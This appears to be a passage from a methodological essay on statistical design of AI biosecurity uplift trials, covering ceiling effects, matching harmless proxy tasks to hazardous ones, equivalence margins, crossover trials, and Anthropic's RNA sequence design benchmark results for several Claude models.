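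The AI arm can run out of room for improvement even when the control score is stable. Suppose 30% of people succeed without AI, 80% with an older model and 95% with a newer one. Twelve people per arm would be enough to distinguish the older model from no AI, but evaluators would need about 72 per arm to distinguish the two models. They should therefore start preparing harder items when the AI arm approaches the maximum score, even if the control arm is still in the target range.

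At that point, evaluators can keep some of the old items as anchors when they pilot the harder ones, because replacing the whole test would make old and new results impossible to compare. A threshold stated in logits could then still apply, whereas a threshold such as "80% correct" would mean something different on the harder test.

Recalibrating a test adds to its initial cost. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but METR says AI systems beat most of them within months, after which those benchmarks can no longer help rule out a risk. It suggests running large trials about twice a year and testing several models in each, since adding another model costs little once participants are in place.

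### Harder tasks or better measures

Instead of making tasks harder, evaluators can measure something with no maximum score, such as how quickly people work or which of two plans a blinded expert prefers. The choice depends partly on whether helping people do something faster counts as dangerous uplift.

Anthropic's April 2026 account of CB-2 is a reason to use harder tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave "significant help" in the sense of making threat actors more productive, but said it wanted the threshold to capture a different risk, a major change in what people could do, such as the change that might come from continuous access to a world-leading expert. A trial that found only a time saving would not establish such a change, so evaluators would need a task that most unaided participants could not complete.

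The Active Site paper gives more weight to partial progress, arguing that measuring individual steps can reveal effects that a pass-or-fail result misses and that people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually. Speed also matters for experts who could finish the work without AI. Anthropic said Mythos Preview might save experts substantial time, but was unsure how much the model could speed up threat actors who already had the necessary expertise. A harder task would not resolve that uncertainty if those actors could already complete the task that matters.

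Measuring completion time has a practical advantage in small trials. Suppose everyone finishes, AI halves the time they take, and the natural logarithm of completion time has a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure). About nine people per arm would then give 80% power, and an expert study could plausibly recruit that many. The calculation fails if many people run out of time or if those with AI submit worse work. Preferences between plans also have no ceiling, but they show only which plan is better, and both could be unworkable.

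Harder tasks are better when the threshold concerns people gaining a new capability, even though they need more piloting and may produce another floor effect. To measure whether people who are already capable work faster, evaluators should keep a task that experts can finish and record how long they take. A trial can do both if it includes both kinds of task, but evaluators must decide beforehand how much time saved would matter, because time savings have no natural pass mark.

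## Matching a harmless task to the hazardous task it represents

Participants usually work on a harmless proxy task instead of the hazardous task that worries evaluators. Evaluators treat the results as evidence about hazardous work, which is reasonable only if the two tasks are about equally hard for similar reasons. Otherwise, the proxy task can leave plenty of room for improvement and still provide little evidence about biological weapons.

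Evaluators have little choice but to use proxies. Many countries outlaw work on biological weapons and restrict who may handle dangerous pathogens. In a laboratory, a participant's mistake could infect someone. Written tasks remove that risk but create an information hazard, since a participant who does well produces a plan that someone else could use. Publicly available models often refuse hazardous requests, so a trial that used them would partly measure refusals. Laboratory trials therefore rely on substitutes. Los Alamos used its bacterial task, and Active Site used harmless tasks that model a virology workflow.

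### What "equally hard" has to mean

Two tasks are equally hard if the same people, with the same time and tools, would succeed on both about equally often and fail for similar reasons. Comparing averages from different groups can't establish this.

Two tasks can also have the same average success rate in a single group and still be a poor match. If ten virologists and ten computational biologists attempted both tasks, the virologists might all solve the harmless task and fail the hazardous one, while the computational biologists did the reverse. Both tasks would have a success rate of 50%, but they would need different skills. An AI system that was good only at programming might then let the virologists solve the hazardous task without helping anyone with the harmless one.

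The reasons for failure matter because AI corrects some kinds of failure better than others. Suppose that 40% of biologists succeed on each task. On the harmless task, 50% fail because they lack a fact and 10% because they choose a bad plan. On the hazardous task, those figures are reversed. A model that supplied every missing fact but gave no useful advice about plans would raise success to 90% on the harmless task and only 50% on the hazardous one. Real models can have this imbalance. In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model reliably recombined published knowledge but showed poor strategic judgement. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors than those who didn't.

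Faulty scoring can produce failures that don't reflect a lack of skill. On an automated test involving the screening of DNA orders, Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria for seven of ten targets, while the generally more capable Mythos Preview met them for none. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's result mainly to a grading script that penalised a reasonable approach. By September 2026 it planned to retire the test, because it increasingly doubted that the scores meaningfully indicated whether a design would work biologically.

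### Comparing skills, ratings and anchor items

The easiest way to look for a mismatch is to list and compare the general skills each task needs, such as searching the literature, analysing data, designing experiments or planning with limited resources. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical version of this comparison. In its example, experts rate each task on 18 characteristics covering cognitive demands, subject knowledge, resources and risk. A formula then converts the two sets of ratings into a similarity score.

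Their worked example compares designing a protocol for a harmless protein with planning how to acquire dual-use materials, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. They calculate an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid proxy, based on a similarity score of 0.78. They present the ratings and the result as illustrations, and the method needs more work before evaluators could rely on it. With the same assumed parameters, a harmless task with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being a valid proxy. The score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, because doubling the weight of every characteristic halves the score.

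Cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two sets of ratings have the same pattern, avoids the scaling problem. It is 0.90 for the worked example if every characteristic counts equally, and 0.99 without the four risk characteristics. Leaving out risk makes sense, because a good proxy should be less risky than the task it represents. But neither figure shows that the tasks are equally hard. Cosine similarity ignores the overall level of the ratings, so a task with every rating half as high would count as a perfect match. In the worked example, the hazardous task has higher ratings for complexity and expertise.

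To find out which proxies are valid, Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring uplift on both tasks in many pairs of hazardous and proxy tasks, and requiring a correlation of at least 0.25. This threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in uplift. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee equal uplift. If AI always helped twice as much with the hazardous task as with its proxy, the correlation would be perfect, but the proxy would still understate the danger. The check also requires measuring uplift on hazardous tasks, which evaluators use proxies to avoid. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest showing that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before using it to draw conclusions about less similar ones.

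Experts with security clearance can read both tasks in full and rate their difficulty. Evaluators should mix the pair with other tasks and hide which two they hope to match, so that raters don't look for similarities. However, evaluators can't hide which tasks are dangerous, and raters may mistake danger for difficulty.

One advantage of rating both tasks is that an expert who is equally optimistic about both will still judge the difference correctly, but errors that affect only one task don't cancel out. If the typical error for each task is 0.8 logits, about the size of the errors in Benton's study of school examinations, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error in the difference is about 1.1 logits. Ratings can therefore identify a proxy that is 3 logits too easy, but they are too imprecise to show that two tasks match.

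Evaluators can use anchor items to compare cleared specialists who attempt the hazardous task with other biologists who attempt the proxy, but the comparison is imprecise with ten people in each group. Evaluators can learn more from the same number of people if everyone attempts both tasks.

### Giving both tasks to the same experts

Most biologists can't attempt the hazardous task, so evaluators write a redacted version. It keeps the same kind of reasoning but removes names, quantities and anything else that would help someone carry out the work. Each expert answers both the redacted version and the harmless task on paper, and half the experts start with the harmless task. Cleared reviewers should check the redacted version before the experts see it. The answers need secure storage because an expert may fill in details that the question left out.

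In this invented example, 20 experts attempt both.

| | Succeeded on the redacted version | Failed the redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the harmless task | 7 | 6 |
| Failed the harmless task | 2 | 5 |

Thirteen experts succeeded on the harmless task and nine on the redacted version. The 12 who passed both or failed both provide no information about which is harder. The estimate comes from the other eight, six of whom succeeded only on the harmless task and two only on the redacted version:

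difference in difficulty = ln(6/2) = 1.10 logits

standard error = √(1/6 + 1/2) = 0.82 logits

95% interval = 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.82, or about −0.5 to 2.7 logits

As in the Rasch model, each expert's ability cancels out, so it doesn't matter if some of the 20 are much stronger than others. The two success rates, 65% and 45%, differ by only 0.82 logits because averaging over people of different ability makes the gap look smaller. The interval is approximate, and an exact method gives an even wider one, from −0.6 to 3.4.

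The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but this does not show that the tasks match, because the interval also includes very large differences. If half of all biologists can do the harmless task, the share who can do the redacted version could be anywhere from 6% to 62%. A smaller study would have been even more likely to find no significant difference, yet it would not have been better evidence of a match.

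To show that two tasks match, evaluators need to decide in advance how large a difference they can tolerate, which is called the equivalence margin. They then use two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the redacted version is harder by more than the margin and the other that it is easier by more than the margin. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the same method for any claim that AI has no important effect. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed only if the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −0.2 to 2.4 logits, so with a margin of ±1 logit the evaluators would have shown neither a match nor a mismatch.

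If evaluators chose the margin after seeing the results, they could settle on ±2.5 logits and announce a match. It is better to base the margin on the smallest AI benefit that would change a decision. If that benefit is a tripling of the odds of success, or 1.1 logits, a margin of ±1 would allow a mismatch nearly as large as the effect the trial is meant to detect. A margin of ±0.5 is more defensible. Evaluators could also set a narrower margin for proxies that are harder than the hazardous task, because participants' failures on them may give false reassurance.

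The table shows how many experts a study would need for an 80% chance of demonstrating a match between two tasks that are equally hard. It assumes that 40% of experts succeed on exactly one of the two tasks, as in the example.

| Margin | Possible success on the redacted version if half succeed on the harmless task | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 logits | 38% to 62% | About 345 |
| ±1 logit | 27% to 73% | About 88 |
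| ±1.5 logits | 18% to 82% | About 40 |

Detailed rubric scores are a more practical way to match two tasks than a single pass-or-fail result, because no biosecurity team is likely to find the 345 suitable experts that pass-or-fail results would require. If the difference between an expert's two scores has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure), 20 experts would give roughly an 80% chance of showing that equally hard tasks match to within ten points. Near the middle of the scale, ten points is about 0.4 logits. The same graders would have to mark both tasks, using equally strict rubrics. For short questions, evaluators can instead give each expert many pairs and match one set of questions with the other, although individual pairs may still differ in difficulty.

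Evaluators should also report the whole table, because the calculation ignores most of it. In the earlier case of virologists and computational biologists, ten people succeeded only on the harmless task and ten only on the other, so the estimated difference would be zero. The other two cells show the mismatch, because nobody succeeded on both tasks or failed both. In the 20-expert example, the correlation between the two results is 0.24, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the tasks might draw on much the same skills or on unrelated ones. Reviewers can look for further evidence by sorting the failures on each task into the same broad categories, such as missing knowledge, faulty analysis and poor planning.

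A redacted version is also a proxy. Removing details may make the task easier, because participants no longer have to find them, or harder, because they have less context. A few cleared specialists could attempt both the full and redacted versions in a secure setting. This group would be too small to prove that the versions match, but it could reveal that the redaction had removed the hardest part.

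### Crossover trials

Evaluators can also use matched tasks in uplift trials to test each expert both with and without AI. One critic of the Active Site trial proposed this design for experts because they differ so much from one another. Evaluators would group the experts by degree and years of experience. Each expert would do one task with only internet access and a matched task with both internet access and AI. Half would do the AI task first.

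Such a trial might find that researchers with two to five years of postdoctoral experience finish a routine laboratory task in 40% less time with AI. A commenter replied that with about 100 experts, ordinary random assignment would balance the two arms well enough. That is true, but few biosecurity trials with experts have had nearly that many participants.

The gain in precision depends on r, the correlation between an expert's scores on the two tasks when neither involves AI:

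experts needed in a crossover trial = experts needed in a two-arm trial × (1 − r) / 2

The formula divides by two because everyone provides a result both with and without AI. The rest of the gain comes from removing differences between experts. The formula assumes that scores vary equally in both conditions and that AI helps everyone by about the same amount.

| Correlation between an expert's two scores | Experts needed to match a two-arm trial of 48 | Tasks completed in total |
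|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 |

The more widely experts differ in general ability, the higher the correlation and the greater the saving. If they differ mainly in specialty and the two tasks favour different specialties, the correlation will be low, and the trial will need nearly as many hours of expert work as a two-arm trial, though still fewer people.

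A crossover trial can still need matched tasks. Suppose everyone does task A without AI and task B with it, AI improves performance by 1.1 logits, and B is 1.1 logits harder than A. The extra difficulty would cancel out the benefit, and the measured uplift would be zero. If B were 1.1 logits easier, the measured uplift would be 2.2 logits, or a ninefold increase in the odds of success. Having half the experts start with AI would not help, because they would still use it only on B.

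To correct for a difference in difficulty between tasks A and B, half the experts can use AI on A and the other half on B. If AI's true benefit is 1.1 logits and B is harder than A by the same amount, the experts who use AI on B will show a benefit of zero and those who use it on A will show 2.2, which average to the correct 1.1. Varying the order of the tasks as well creates four groups. With this design, a moderate mismatch in difficulty does little damage, but a large one still wastes data. If almost nobody can do B even with AI, half the trial has a floor effect. If AI helps more with one task than the other, the average won't match its benefit on either task.

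It's harder to correct for what participants learn from AI during the first task. Ordinary practice affects both orders equally, so it averages out, but only people who use AI first can apply what they learned from it to the task without AI. Suppose AI improves performance by 1 logit, and people who use it first keep half of that benefit on their second task. Their two results will differ by only 0.5 logits, compared with 1 logit for those who started without AI, so the trial's estimate will be 0.75 logits. Medical crossover trials often leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can wear off, but biologists are unlikely to forget a useful method in a few weeks.

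Evaluators can compare the groups on the first task alone, before anyone could have carried over knowledge from AI. That comparison is fair, but it reduces the study to a small two-arm trial. Evaluators can also choose tasks that need the same skill but different facts, though such tasks are harder to match. The surest way to make two tasks equally hard is to make them nearly identical, which is also when participants can apply the most from the first task to the second. Crossover designs therefore suit tasks of an hour or two better than 16-hour protocols, which would also take 32 hours of each expert's time because each expert completes two.

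Evaluators have rarely measured uplift by testing the same people in both conditions. Only one of the nine public studies of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list did so. That study, in which 62 of Meta's own volunteers worked on a cybersecurity challenge, found no significant effect.

### The RNA sequence design task

Unlike most proxies, the biological design task that Anthropic runs with Dyno Therapeutics has a sizeable human baseline. Participants receive a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, but they aren't told what was measured. They must predict the numbers for other sequences and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. The sequences and objectives are unpublished, so neither people nor models can look up the answer. The 57 people in the baseline were among the strongest candidates in the US job market for biologists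 who use machine learning.

Anthropic considers the task an early indicator of the ability to design novel sequences, a common early step in several kinds of hazardous work. It calls success "necessary but insufficient" for that ability. The task matches the data analysis, modelling and design skills used in the hazardous work but deliberately leaves out the biological context, so it can't test whether someone knows which function to aim for or whether a design would work outside the measurement.

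People had two to three hours. Models had a graphics processor, up to one million tokens (the units of text that models process) and a two-hour limit on tool use. Each model made eight attempts, and Anthropic compares the average score with the 75th-percentile and best human scores. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and about 0 if it is no better than chance. The design score is the measured function of the best sequence submitted.

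Anthropic published these figures in May 2026, along with two newer measures.

| Measure | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | Human scores available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best design | 11.22 | 10.06 | Yes |
| Median design | 8.98 | 6.84 | No |
| Prediction, all sequences | 0.768 | 0.786 | Yes |
| Prediction, top 5% of sequences | 0.214 | −0.029 | No |

Both models exceeded the 90th percentile of human scores on prediction, but only Mythos Preview passed the 75th percentile on design. A single combined score could have hidden this difference. The prediction score also hides a difference between the models. Opus 4.8 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at ordering the whole set of sequences, but its ordering of the best ones was no better than chance. Anthropic considers the ordering of the best sequences more important because a designer would develop only those.

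The human data don't include the newer measures, so nobody knows how people would do on them. A person who scored 0.786 on the whole set might also have failed to rank the top sequences, or might have ranked them well. Anthropic still applies its two human standards to the original measures, which keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the skill it now considers most relevant. Evaluators who collect expert baselines should keep participants' full submissions so they can rescore them when a better measure appears.

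In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 passed the 75th percentile on both original measures and the 90th on prediction. In one of eight attempts, it predicted better than the best human participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in the US labour market on tasks of this kind. This is a stronger claim than the published standards support, because the average attempt did not clearly beat the best human on either measure. But the average may understate the risk, because someone who could check designs in a laboratory could run the model eight times and keep the best result.

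A second Dyno task is closer to real biology. Models are told that they are predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will still assemble correctly. By reasoning alone, Mythos 5.1 outperformed a specialised protein model that Anthropic uses as a reference. No human baseline exists for this task, so its difficulty for experts is unknown.

### Whether the people had an advantage

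The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision argued that the RNA task may have underestimated the model. They estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, pricing its million tokens at $50 and suitable scientists' time at about $150 to $250 an hour. At those prices, two to three hours of work would cost six to 15 times as much as the tokens, so their range presumably allows for other costs, such as the graphics processor. They asked Anthropic to give the model more computing power, show how its score changes with the amount, or explain the existing limit.

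In a separate test described in Anthropic's card, models had 24 hours, two million tokens, and the reports and scores from eight earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. That suggests the standard conditions had held it back, but the test added the extra resources and the earlier reports together, so it is unclear which of them helped. Anthropic does not compare these results with the human scores, because no participant saw earlier attempts.

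Another possible defence of the standard conditions is that they give people and models similar amounts of time. Which resource to equalise depends on what evaluators want to know. Equal time is reasonable for ranking a model against job candidates. But CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, which would be unlikely to stop at $50, so the reviewers are right that Anthropic should test the model with a much larger budget for that decision. People might also do better with a week than with three hours, so a full comparison would measure both at several budgets.

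The reviewers were more concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks. They recommended that, at a minimum, an independent assessor see all the unpublished evidence and publish its conclusions. An independent assessment would be particularly useful for proxy tasks, since the public can't compare a harmless task with a hazardous one that evaluators must keep secret.

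### Objections to proxies

Even if people find two tasks equally hard, AI may help more with one than the other. Harmless procedures usually have more published protocols, tutorials and troubleshooting advice, which models may have learned in training. A harmless proxy task could then exaggerate how much AI would help with hazardous work. But unaided participants can find the same material by searching, and they may have practised the harmless procedure for years, so AI would help them less. These effects work in opposite directions, so evaluators can't correct for them by reducing every proxy result by a fixed amount.

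Evaluators can look for proxies with about as much published guidance as the hazardous task, or use unpublished data as Dyno does. They can also run the AI system alone on both tasks in a secure setting. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI alone in every uplift study to find out whether people add anything to its work, and the same results would help with matching. If a model solved the harmless task 80% of the time and the hazardous one 50% of the time, the gap would be 1.4 logits. If people had found the two tasks equally hard, evaluators would then have good reason to think the proxy overstated AI's help.

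Refusals can also make the two tasks differ, since a model that helps freely with the proxy may decline the hazardous task. Evaluators usually remove the model's safeguards for both tasks and assess separately how well the safeguards work. This is difficult in practice. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier version without safeguards for the human exercises and the final version for the Dyno tasks. The earlier version still refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks, and Anthropic suspects that it was also worse at judging its own plans. Comparing the harmless and hazardous results in that card therefore also means comparing two versions of the model.

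Vaccaro and colleagues support using proxies but raise a broader objection. Studies of beneficial work measure how much AI helps typical users with openly described methods, whereas misuse involves concealed methods and the most determined users. Evaluators can reproduce some of these conditions in a harmless task, for instance by withholding expert advice or feedback on intermediate results, and can report the best participants' results alongside the average. They can't ethically reproduce a malicious person's motivation, and bonuses are only a rough substitute.

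The Mythos 5.1 exercises show why the objection is hard to dismiss. In the harmless crop-disease exercise, graders could not reliably tell generalists' plans from specialists'. When Anthropic's own science fellows used the model on a hazardous design problem, reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps. The participants and tasks differed, so this contrast could have arisen even if the model was equally useful in both exercises. To settle whether the model helps more with defensive work, the same people would have to attempt matched versions of both problems.

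A more practical test uses several proxies that are equally hard for people but differ in how much has been published about them. If AI helps about equally with all of them, documentation probably matters little. If uplift falls from 1.5 logits on the best-documented proxy to 0.5 on the least documented (invented figures), evaluators should expect uplift closer to 0.5 on a poorly documented hazardous task.
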